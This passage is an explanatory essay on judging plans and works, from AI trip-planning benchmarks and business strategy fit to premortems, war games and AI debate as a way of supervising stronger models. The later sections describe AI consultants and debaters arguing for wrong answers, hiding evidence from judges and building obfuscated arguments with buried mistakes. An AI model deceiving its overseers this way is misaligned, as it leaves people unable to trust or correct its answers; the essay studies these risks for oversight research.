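Any checker, whether a program or a model with a list, covers only the constraints someone wrote down. The friends could bring their trip down to exactly £900 by moving to a hotel that costs £40 less a night but is 75 minutes from the centre. The new plan passes every rule about money and time, but they would spend five hours of a three-day trip on buses. Whether that is acceptable is a matter of taste. However, they would also still go straight from the station to the museum with their suitcases, and they could be turned away because many museums don't admit large bags.

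A solver can make this worse. If the rules include a budget but don't restrict location, the solver can pick the distant hotel, and one that minimises cost will tend to pick it because it is cheap.

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how common such plans are. Its benchmark gives agents a description of the traveller and several rounds of changing requests. Besides rule-based checks, four AI models rate each activity from the traveller's point of view. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the best plans overall. It met constraints on dates, party size and budget at least 95% of the time, but 99% of its valid plans had problems with pace, such as packed days or too little rest, and 97% were tiring.

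Those figures are probably too high to take literally. A check that almost every plan fails can't be used to separate good trips from bad ones, and the standard may be stricter than real travellers would apply. The ratings are also only AI models' estimates of what tires people. Chen and colleagues had people check them in 50 cases, but they say that testing with real travellers is still needed. Even so, it makes sense that rewarding plans for including everything the traveller asked for would lead to packed days.

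### Finding the constraints that nobody wrote down

One way to check unstated needs is to write down the usual ones in advance. TREK has 13 types of traveller, such as elderly people or families with children, each with a list of required facilities. A program then checks whether the bookings provide them. This was the hardest part of the test even for GPT-5.6, which failed it in 53.7% of the tasks where it applied. Its next most frequent failure affected 13.3%. So some unstated needs can become ordinary rules, and a travel company could add a new rule whenever a customer complains.

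The rules are still rough. A hotel seems to pass if it has any one facility from the traveller's list, so one with a lift but no accessible bathroom could pass even if the traveller asked for both. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed rules may not cover everything.

Another reply is that agents could ask users what they want. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) tests whether agents can draw out a user's unstated preferences in conversation. That would help with the distant hotel, since the friends could say how far they are willing to travel. It would help less with the suitcases, because the friends may not have thought of them either. Trip+ suggests that models have trouble using the answers. When a request was ambiguous, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly between planning, asking and declining 77% of the time. After the user cleared up the ambiguity, its final plans met 72% of the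 new requirements. When something changed, such as the weather, it usually noticed that it had to replan, but its revised plans met only 60% of the new requirements. The friends face a change like this when their train is late, and WorldTravel deliberately leaves out such delays.

People also discover what they want by looking at a plan. In the U-Define study, five of the twelve participants turned soft preferences into hard rules after seeing plans that ignored those preferences. This is a good reason to show travellers a draft early, even a flawed one, instead of trying to collect every requirement first.

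Finally, the traveller can read the finished plan. Once a checker has verified the times and prices, people can concentrate on noticing problems with the buses and suitcases, and three days of bookings take a few minutes to read. This works because a trip is short and the people taking it largely agree on what they want, whereas people may disagree about the goals of a long-term strategy.

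## Judging whether a company's or government's strategy holds together

The friends in London find out within three days whether their plan works, but a company or government may wait years to learn whether its strategy works, and by then many other things will have affected the result. A strategy also contains few rules as precise as a museum's opening hours, so a program can't check much of it. Someone has to judge whether the main choices suit each other and the outside world.

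### Liz Claiborne's matching choices

Nicolaj Siggelkow's *Change in the Presence of Fit* (2001) follows the strategy of the clothing company Liz Claiborne through success, failure and recovery, from the company's start in 1976 to late 1997. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, describes the company as the largest maker of women's fashion clothing in the United States.

Liz Claiborne sold mainly to the growing number of women in professional jobs. Its choices included:

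- collections of jackets, skirts and blouses that went together
- special areas in department stores that showed a whole collection
- six collections a year, when most companies made four
- cheap contractors, mostly in Asia, who needed orders months in advance
- no reorders during a season

These choices supported each other. A customer who liked a jacket found the matching skirt next to it. A new collection arrived about every two months, so a store that sold out soon had new clothes to sell, and refusing reorders did little harm. Because stores ordered everything in advance, the company could use slow, distant factories without guessing demand or keeping much stock.

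Around 1990, many department stores were deep in debt after takeovers, and several went bankrupt. They wanted to hold less stock and to reorder whatever sold well. Women were also starting to wear more casual clothes to work.

Liz Claiborne began to accept reorders but kept its slow production. Its contractors could not make another batch of blouses in the few weeks a store would wait, so the company had to make extra clothes in advance and store them. Under the old rules, the stores had carried the risk of unsold stock, but now the company carried much of it. Faster production would have kept that risk small. Annual profit fell from about $223 million in 1991 to about $83 million in 1994.

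Siggelkow calls this kind of shift in the market a "fit-conserving" change. The old choices still suited each other, but together they no longer suited the customers. Siggelkow argues that managers find this especially hard to deal with. A production manager who asked whether slow factories suited the rest of the old system would have found that they did.

Paul Charron, who joined in 1994 and became chief executive the next year, changed many of the choices together. The company moved some production closer to the United States, shortened the time from design to delivery, improved its data on what stores were selling, and offered more casual clothes. Reorders then made sense because the company could make more of what sold. By 1997 profit was back to about $185 million.

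The case is good evidence that such a trap can exist, since the mechanism is clear and Siggelkow traced it over two decades. It is weaker evidence of how much of the fall and recovery came from fit, because the company also cut costs, the American economy improved, and nobody can observe what would have happened if only the reorder policy had changed.

### Two changes that pay only together

Economists call two choices complementary if making one raises the value of making the other. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the idea for companies in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990). The table uses invented profits, in millions of dollars, for a company like Liz Claiborne.

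| | Slow production | Fast production |
|---|---|---|
| **No reorders** | 10 | 7 |
| **Reorders** | 6 | 14 |

The company's profit starts at 10. If it accepts reorders without speeding up production, it has to store clothes that may not sell, and profit falls to 6. If it speeds up production without accepting reorders, it pays more per garment for speed it can't use, and profit falls to 7. If it does both, profit rises to 14.

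A reviewer who assessed each proposal separately would correctly report that reorders lose 4 and fast production loses 3. Subtracting both losses gives a predicted profit of 3, which is 11 too low because neither assessment includes the extra 11 that comes from making both changes together.

Complementary choices create a trap only when each change alone lowers profit. If the four profits were 10, 11, 12 and 16, the choices would still be complementary, but each change would raise profit by itself and the company could make them in either order. Even in a trap, a manager who knows the whole table can make the changes one at a time, starting with production because that costs less in the meantime. A manager who doesn't know it will probably abandon the first change when profit falls.

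*The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (1997), by Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, is the best-known evidence from many workplaces. It covers 36 similar steel production lines owned by 17 companies. Lines that combined incentive pay, teams, flexible jobs, job security and training were substantially more productive than traditional ones. Adopting one of these practices alone had little or no effect. This was not an experiment, so better managers may have been more likely to adopt the full set, but the study also compared lines before and after they changed their practices.

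### Copying someone else's strategy

Michael Porter's essay *What Is Strategy?* (1996) made fit between a company's choices a central idea in business strategy. Porter distinguished choices that are merely consistent with the overall strategy from choices that strengthen each other. Southwest Airlines, for example, flew short routes with a single type of aircraft and offered no meals, assigned seats or baggage transfers to other airlines. These choices helped it get planes back in the air within about 15 minutes, so it needed fewer planes. Continental copied parts of this approach on some routes while remaining a full-service airline on others. According to Porter, its late flights and cancellations drew a thousand complaints a day.

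A strategy made up of many choices is hard to copy exactly. If it consists of 25 choices and a rival copies each one correctly with probability 0.9, the rival will get 22 or 23 right on average, but the chance of copying all 25 is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. For an even chance of a perfect copy, the rival would have to get each choice right about 97% of the time.

If a rival copies each of a company's choices correctly 90% of the time, and the choices are independent, it still gets about 90% of the benefit. Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of complex strategies*, studied what happens when the choices interact. The model's two settings are the number of yes-or-no choices a company makes and how many other choices affect each one's contribution to performance. If each contribution depends on five choices, including its own, the rival is certain to match it only by copying all five correctly, which happens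 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. The other 41% of the contributions could be almost anything.

The rival could fix the mistakes by changing one choice at a time and keeping whatever helps. This finds the best strategy if the choices don't interact. If every choice affects every other, the rival can't use the result of one combination to predict the next. Each combination of 25 choices has 25 neighbours that differ in one choice, and the chance that it beats them all is 1 in 26. There are 33,554,432 combinations, so on average about 1.3 million of them are traps, where changing any one choice makes things worse but a better combination usually exists elsewhere. A computer could list all the combinations in seconds, but the rival can learn what each one is worth only by running it.

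Real strategies fall between these extremes. In *Reproducing knowledge* (2001), Rivkin compared a rival copying a company's strategy with the company repeating that strategy somewhere new. Both can easily reproduce a simple strategy, and neither can reproduce an extremely intricate one. If the strategy is moderately complex and the company has better information than the rival, the company can reproduce it but the rival can't.

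Much like the rival, an outside reviewer can list what a company does with 90% accuracy and still have a poor idea of why it succeeds. People inside the company have better information, but they may be the last to notice that the whole system is out of date, as Liz Claiborne's managers found.

### What a government checklist measures

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tried to assess government strategies systematically. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration issued seven national strategies related to terrorism. In March 2003 a congressional committee asked GAO whether they fitted together into a cohesive framework. GAO replied that this was difficult to answer definitively at that point, and that the strategies' value would lie in how agencies carried them out.

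A year later, in *Combating Terrorism* (Yim, 2004), GAO asked the more manageable question of whether national strategies address six characteristics that they should all ideally have. GAO's staff compiled the list from laws, earlier reports, planning research and expert advice because no agreed list existed. A strategy "addresses" a characteristic if it explicitly mentions all of its elements, even without any detail, and "partially addresses" it if it mentions some of them.

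Seven strategies were each rated on six characteristics. Of the 42 ratings, only 7 were "addresses", 26 were "partially addresses" and 9 were "does not address". None of the strategies estimated its costs.

GAO still uses the list. *Rebuilding Iraq* (2006) applied it to the American strategy for Iraq, and *Quantum Computing* (2026) applied it to the quantum computing part of a national research strategy.

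| Characteristic | What GAO looks for | Iraq, 2006 | Quantum computing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | Why the strategy exists, what it covers and how officials developed it | generally | fully |
| Problem definition and risk assessment | The problems and threats it is meant to deal with | generally | fully |
| Goals, activities and performance measures | What it should achieve, by what steps, and how to measure progress | generally | partially |
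| Resources, investments and risk management | What it will cost and where the money should go | partially | partially |
| Roles, responsibilities and coordination | Who will do what, and who settles disputes | partially | partially |
| Integration and implementation | How it relates to other strategies and to the plans of those who carry it out | partially | partially |

These ratings mostly test whether the parts of a strategy are present. A strategy could name its goals, costs and responsible agencies and get full marks even if the money would pay for only half the goals. The last two characteristics come closest to testing whether the parts fit together, but GAO mainly checks whether the documents discuss coordination and integration, which they can do even if the plans are incompatible.

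The Iraq report shows the difference well because GAO examined the strategy's assumptions in a separate section. The original 2003 plan assumed that the country would be fairly safe, that American money would help restore oil, electricity and water services to pre-war levels, and that Iraq and other countries would help pay for the rest. By 2006 none of these assumptions had held.

The assumptions also depended on each other. Planners expected Iraq to produce about 2.8 to 3 million barrels of oil a day by the end of 2004, and the revenue could help pay for reconstruction. But insurgents attacked the pipelines, and in March 2006 production was about 2 million barrels a day. Meanwhile the planned size of the Iraqi security forces grew from about 162,000 to 325,500, and between 2004 and 2006 the administration moved $3.5 billion away from water and electricity, partly to pay for security. Some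 finished projects also failed because Iraq lacked the means to run them. By June 2005, water and sanitation projects worth about $52 million, out of roughly $200 million completed, were working below normal capacity or not at all.

GAO concluded that it was unclear how the United States would reach its goals in Iraq, even though the strategy did well on three of the six characteristics, including its discussion of risks. Both findings can be true because a document can describe an insurgency accurately without showing how the plan will succeed despite it. The first finding is more important, and people reached it by following one assumption through to the next, which the table had no row for.

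GAO was also looking back after three years of violence, so the failed assumptions were much easier to spot in 2006 than they would have been in 2003. The president announced a new strategy in January 2007 (Dodaro, 2008, *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq*). This change fits GAO's doubts, but by then the violence was obvious to everyone.

A good defence of the checklist is that nobody can check the fit between parts that are missing. If a strategy gives no costs, a reader can't tell whether the budget matches the goals. In the quantum computing case, officials told GAO that national objectives were impractical for such a young technology and that each agency would set its own. The Department of Energy had done so, with targets such as 10,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) within ten years. GAO replied that separate plans do not ensure that the agencies' objectives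 support the national goals. Without national objectives, a reader has little to compare the department's targets with.

GAO's reviewers also notice problems of fit when they read closely. Yim reported that the money laundering strategy had more priorities than agencies could achieve in a reasonable time, and did not rank them. GAO rated its goals "partially addresses", the same rating it gave the other six strategies. As with rubrics for novels, the written comments are more useful than the scores.

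### Tests of consistency

Richard Rumelt, a scholar of business strategy, proposed a more direct test in *The Evaluation of Business Strategy* (1980). A strategy's goals and policies should not conflict with each other. Since conflicts are often hard to see on paper, Rumelt suggested looking for signs of them in the organisation. Coordination problems may continue even after the people involved have changed. One department's success may count as another's failure. Or people may keep bringing operating problems to top management because the policies don't settle them.

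Consistency is one of Rumelt's four tests of a strategy. Another, consonance, asks whether the strategy suits its environment and the changes under way in it. In 1991, Liz Claiborne's old strategy would have passed the consistency test but failed the consonance test. When the company accepted reorders without speeding up production, its strategy moved closer to what stores wanted but was no longer consistent.

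Rumelt's signs are useful because they appear before the final result. They are also ambiguous, since some conflict between departments is healthy. A sales team usually wants more variety than a factory does, and if the two never argue, the company might be neglecting one of them. Checking 25 choices in pairs for conflicts takes only 300 comparisons, but it would miss a conflict that appears only when three are considered together, like the one between the three teams sharing a test bench.

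### The premortem

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After the team learns the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends a few minutes independently writing down possible reasons. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has heard them all. The planners then look for ways to strengthen the plan.

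The method suits problems of fit because it starts by supposing that the whole strategy has failed. A warehouse manager at Liz Claiborne might not have questioned the sales department's reorder policy, but if the leader had said that the policy had failed, the manager could have described a building full of unsold jackets. The method also helps people say things they may know but would rather keep to themselves. In one of Klein's examples, an executive said that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired.

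Klein's article also helped to spread the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The source is *Back to the Future* (1989), by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which found that people gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they were told that the event had definitely happened. Whether they looked forwards or backwards in time made little difference. So the study supports telling a team that the plan has failed, but it didn't test whether this makes the team's explanations more accurate.

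*Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010), by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, provides more direct evidence. They asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, using a premortem or another method, such as criticising the plan or listing its pros and cons. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. This is useful if people are overconfident, as planners often are. But the experiment did not measure whether people could tell good plans from bad ones, and a method that made them doubt every plan equally would also have lowered their confidence.

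In a premortem, people can also keep inventing failures for any plan, even an excellent one, and a vivid story may seem more likely than it is. A premortem is therefore better for finding specific worries to investigate than for judging whether the plan is good.

### Red teams and war games

A red team is a group whose job is to attack a plan, often by playing the opponent. In a war game, two or more sides respond to each other's moves under a set of rules, which can reveal problems that nobody foresaw when reading the plan.

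The best-known example is Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002 that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. He sent messages by motorcycle so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 warships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what the opposing side could do, and the American side won. Refloating the fleet was reasonable because thousands of people still had other things to test, but the restrictions on the opposing side meant that the win was no longer good evidence for the American plan.

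One game is also weak evidence of how often a plan would succeed, since dice and individual decisions affect the outcome. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, describes a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that they ran 24 times under different assumptions. The invasion failed in most versions, with heavy losses on all sides. Comparing the versions was more informative than the overall tally because it showed what the defence depended on, such as the United States being able to use its bases in Japan. A military planner could treat that as an assumption to check, but the conclusion depends on how realistic the game's rules are.

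There is some evidence that acting out a conflict helps people predict its outcome. Kesten Green (2002) gave people descriptions of six real conflicts, disguised so they wouldn't be recognised, and asked what the parties would decide. People who only thought about the question were right 28% of the time, and game theory experts were right 37% of the time. When students played the parties and interacted, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. Six conflicts are not many, and predicting a decision is easier than judging a ten-year strategy. Still, the result suggests that people find it hard to work out in their heads how several parties will respond to each other.

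### Why it is hard to tell which methods work

One way to validate any of these methods is to check whether the strategies it approves do better, but a single outcome can be weak evidence. Suppose luck matters enough that sound strategies succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 40%. If half of all strategies are sound, one success raises the chance that a strategy was sound only from 50% to 60%.

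If sound strategies succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 40%, even a method that always told them apart would need testing on about 190 strategies, half of them sound, to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. If the method were right three times in four, the strategies it approved would succeed 55% of the time and those it rejected 45%, and the test would need nearly 800 strategies. GAO's first evaluation covered seven, and no company makes hundreds of major strategic decisions under similar conditions.

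Knowing the outcome can also affect how people judge a strategy. In an experiment published in 1975, Barry Staw had small groups of students estimate a company's future sales and earnings, then told each group, at random, that it had done well or badly. Groups told they had done well described themselves as more cohesive and better at communicating. Results may similarly influence managers who are asked after the fact whether their strategy was coherent. Phil Rosenzweig argues in *The Halo Effect* (2007) that this problem undermines much research on successful companies. Siggelkow's study is less vulnerable than most because it describes specific choices, such as refusing reorders, that can be established without relying on anyone's opinion of the company.

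Good advice also changes the outcome. If a premortem reveals a problem and the team fixes it, nobody can be sure that the problem would have made the project fail. If the team ignores the warning and the project succeeds, the warning may have been wrong or the team may have been lucky.

Researchers could avoid some of this by testing whether the methods find known conflicts. They could take detailed strategies, change one choice in each so that it clashes with two others, and compare how often a checklist, a premortem and a war game reveal the clash. Sclar and colleagues similarly planted contradictions in short stories. Testing strategies this way would take weeks instead of years. However, planted conflicts may be easier to find than natural ones, and a strategy without conflicts can still be wrong for its market.

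A company can also make predictions it can test early. Before Liz Claiborne accepted reorders, it could have predicted how many unsold clothes it would hold after one season if the policy was working. The result would have depended partly on fashion and the weather, but the company would have had it within months, while it could still speed up production.

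## Using debate to find flaws in works the judge has not read in full

Debate is meant for cases where the judge can't study the whole work, whereas the people who hear a red team's objections have usually studied the plan. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

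Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The system arguing for Alaska objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather. If both systems argue as well as possible, the single line of argument they pursue is evidence of which answer all the arguments together would support.

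Debate can even settle some claims that have no witness (a short piece of evidence that proves them). Suppose one system says that the heroine of a 40-chapter novel appears in 212 scenes, and the other disagrees. The first must give a count for each half of the book. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, and the opponent picks it. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after six halvings a single chapter is left, whose scenes the judge can count. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers. They also proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class, whereas a judge who only checks finished answers is limited to NP, roughly the problems whose solutions have a witness. However, the proof treats the judge as a reliable algorithm, which people are not.

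Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. In most experiments, the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This simulates the worst case of ordinary training, in which people rate an AI system's answers but can't tell true answers from ones that only sound true.

### Judges who could not read the story

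In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, argue and judge questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had a right answer and a wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote up to 250 characters of it to the judge in each turn, and software marked the genuine quotations.

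*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories but had AI models argue. For each turn, a model wrote 16 arguments and another model chose the most persuasive. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | 84% | 74% |
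| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | people | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, and AI judges were right 48% of the time. The debates between people revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, so the judges did well after seeing very little of it.

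The judges' mistakes suggest why a second debater helps. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater left out important evidence, which happened in 46% of wrong verdicts. Better debaters should make that mistake less often, while better consultants should hide evidence better. With AI models, Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did.

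More recent work also suggests that relying on a single adviser is risky. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy with a single adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure of an answer, AI models persuaded them of false claims about as easily as true ones.

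These results depend on quotations the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story. This is a small problem for novels and code because software can check quotations against the text.

A bigger limitation for judging quality is that the experiments used factual questions. The researchers kept only questions on which every careful reader had chosen the same answer. A question such as whether a story's ending was earned would probably not have passed that filter.

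### When the judge can see the work

Hiding the story gives the debaters an advantage over the judge, but a model acting as judge could remove it by reading the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, code and questions about articles. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate usually also beat letting the judge answer alone, but giving the judge the article worked better than debate. When nothing was hidden, debate helped a little or not at all. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes a similar criticism of most of the positive results, and proposes having the AI systems narrow their disagreement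 as a mediator would.

Experiments that hide a short story from the judge impose an artificial limit, but a person judging a program of several million lines could not realistically read it all. These experiments may therefore be a better model of people supervising very large works than of AI judges that can read a novel in one go.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied debate as a way of producing training labels. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own solution. In debate, a critic also assessed the solution and could agree with it. The judge could always see the problem and the solution.

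Debate improved the labels in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In one of the pairings where debate made no difference, the judge did its own checking in at least two-thirds of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in less than a third with one. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation of when debate helps as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

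They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals added almost nothing. I would not expect that to hold for critiques of a novel, because the rebuttal may depend on a passage the judge has not read.

Elasky and colleagues hope that debate could expose writing that fails through inconsistency between its sections, but they have not tested this.

### Trees of claims about film reviews

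Ought tested dividing the work further in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a tree of evidence, with smaller claims supporting the main one and short quotations supporting each smaller claim. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step. In an ordinary debate, the judge sees the full exchange, but here each judge evaluated a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the tree. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

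When participants saw only the main claim, they were right about 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance. With quotations and rebuttals, accuracy reached 65% for trees with one level of evidence and 69% for trees with two. The experiment did not separate the effect of the rebuttals from that of the supporting quotations. Ought chose the cut-offs behind these figures after seeing the data, and other cut-offs gave results as low as 55%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false.

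The main difficulty was that participants disagreed widely about the same step. With the best cut-offs for two-level trees, participants accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The experiment is some evidence that people can judge an argument in pieces, but the method was far from dependable, even on a one-page review.

### Two passages that conflict

Debate should work best for finding contradictions. Suppose a critic quotes chapter 3 of a novel, where the heroine has never left Norway, and chapter 31, where she remembers her school in Lisbon. The defender quotes chapter 22, where she admits to inventing a childhood abroad to impress her husband's family. The critic replies that she is alone in chapter 31, and quotes the sentence where the narrator describes the memory as real.

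The judge has now read four short passages and can decide whether the lie explains the memory. Another passage might reconcile them, but the defender has a strong incentive to find it. If the defender has read the book carefully and offers no better explanation, that is good evidence that none exists.

This settles only the contradiction the critic raised. The critic may have missed others, so even if the novel's defender won every exchange, that would not prove the novel is consistent.

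### A thread that is never resolved

Suppose that in chapter 6 of a novel, a dying man leaves a sealed letter for his daughter to open on her wedding day. The critic quotes this and says the letter never appears again. The critic can't prove that claim with a quotation, because the evidence is that a scene is missing from 34 chapters. But the defender can refute it by quoting one passage where the letter reappears. If the defender quotes chapter 34, where a maid burns some old papers, the critic can quote the rest of the paragraph, which says the papers were household bills. Unless the defender has another passage, the judge should then side with the critic.

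The judge therefore needs a rule that the defender must produce the missing scene. In experiments without such a rule, judges sometimes accepted false claims when the evidence against them was something missing. In a small test by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued over which digit an image showed, and each could reveal only a few of the image's bright pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. A liar could pass off a 5 as an 8, for example, because the honest program couldn't reveal a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright. In Ought's experiment, participants overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine cases where they wrongly accepted a claim, and the person writing the rebuttal could not quote something that wasn't there.

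Even with the rule, the verdict depends on the defender's skill. Suppose a critic accuses a novel of dropping ten threads and is right about two. If the defender finds an existing resolution 90% of the time, the judge will on average uphold the two true accusations and 0.8 of the eight false ones, so more than a quarter of the upheld accusations would be wrong. Researchers could test this by deleting the scene that resolves a thread from half the copies of a story, much as Ahuja and colleagues planted plot holes in *Finding Flawed Fictions*.

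The same rule works for other documents. If a critic says that a government strategy never explains who will pay for it, the defender only has to point to the page that does.

### A middle that drags

Suppose a critic says that the middle of a novel drags and quotes two pages describing wallpaper in chapter 18. The defender quotes a duel in chapter 20. Both quotations are genuine, but the judge can't learn much about the ten middle chapters from either. The critic then makes a more precise claim, that the heroine's situation doesn't change between chapters 15 and 24. The defender responds by quoting chapter 19, where she learns that her brother is alive.

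The judge can settle that last point against the critic. But the middle may still drag, because one piece of news may not hold a reader's interest for ten chapters. Even if nothing changes, the middle might not drag, since a reader who is afraid for the heroine may be happy to wait. The judge would have to read those chapters to know, and should have read the first fourteen as well.

Irving and colleagues recognised that a debate explores one line of argument, while many judgments combine several. They proposed that one side summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of it. This works perfectly if the parts add up, as in a count of scenes, but they were unsure whether it works in general. Ought ran into this problem with a paragraph in which Ebert implied that a film was good by describing its heroine's bad week. The paragraph as a whole was positive, but no single sentence gave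 much evidence of that.

A judge who can't tell which debater is right but has to choose may side with whoever picked the more vivid quotation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even when a debate leads to the right verdict, it does not control which other true information the judge sees or how the debaters frame it. It would be better to let a debater win by arguing that the judge can't tell, as Irving and colleagues recommend for questions that are too hard. A publisher could then ask twenty people to read the book and note where they lost interest.

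### An architecture that will resist change

Suppose a critic says that an online shop's program will be hard to change, because adding a tax rate means editing the code for invoices, refunds and sales reports. The judge can check this without reading the program, by having an AI agent make the change in a copy and looking at which files it edited. The defender replies that tax rates rarely change, and that adding a payment method, which the shop does every few months, takes one edit. The judge can check the number of edits in the same way.

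Both claims may be true, in which case the disagreement is about which changes the shop will need. Quotations from the code can't settle that, but the company's plans and the history of past changes are relevant evidence. The judge can reach a verdict on particular changes, but can judge the architecture as a whole only by forecasting which changes will come. The consultants who assessed Simula's four systems had the same difficulty, and nobody tested their forecast about large changes.

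Debaters could make their forecasts easier to check by each predicting how much work ten likely changes would take. Developers could then make two of those changes, chosen at random after the predictions. An AI critic who says that a different design would be better could also build it, and the judge could compare how much work the same two changes take in both versions. This would take much more work than a debate, but it would test more than the debaters' ability to argue.

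### Flaws that neither side can find

All of these exchanges depend on the critic being able to point to the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano raised the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a large number is not prime, but for some such numbers no known practical method can find the factors. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, split the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows this is false but doesn't know which range to challenge. If the debater splits each challenged range into ten more, an opponent who guesses has a one in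 ten billion chance of following the smallest factor through ten rounds.

A long plan could have the same problem. Suppose a railway plan contains 400 cost estimates, and every similar railway has cost far more than the plan's total. Both debaters may be confident that some estimates are much too low, but unable to tell which ones without repricing everything. If five are wrong, a critic who picks one estimate at random has a 1.25% chance of finding a wrong one.

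Random checks work when faults are common. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who questions a single AI adviser about a conference schedule. If the schedule has to meet *J* requirements and breaks at least one, checking a random requirement exposes a fault with probability at least 1/*J*. If a tenth of the requirements are broken, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one of 400 is broken, it takes about 1,200 random checks, with repeats allowed, for the same chance, so it would be quicker to check all 400.

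The debaters could instead write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version may be too long to produce, even when the version an AI system can check is short. For a large change to a program, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say, the debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

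Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is for the opponent to estimate how likely each part is to be wrong, without having to find the mistake:

1. The prover splits the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each one is true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

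The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false, nobody can tell which, and the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1, so it earns little. If the prover hides the mistake again in the next round, the error is at most about 0.01. The prover therefore no longer wins with a false claim just because nobody can find the flaw in it.

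An honest prover can win if it knows the answers to all the smaller claims that might come up and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*, for some fairly small number *ρ*. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. Overturning that majority would take mistakes in a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* is 4, and a 5% doubt about each study makes the conclusion at most 20% doubtful. If an argument instead has ten steps and needs all of them, *ρ* is 10, and a 10% doubt about each step could make the conclusion completely doubtful.

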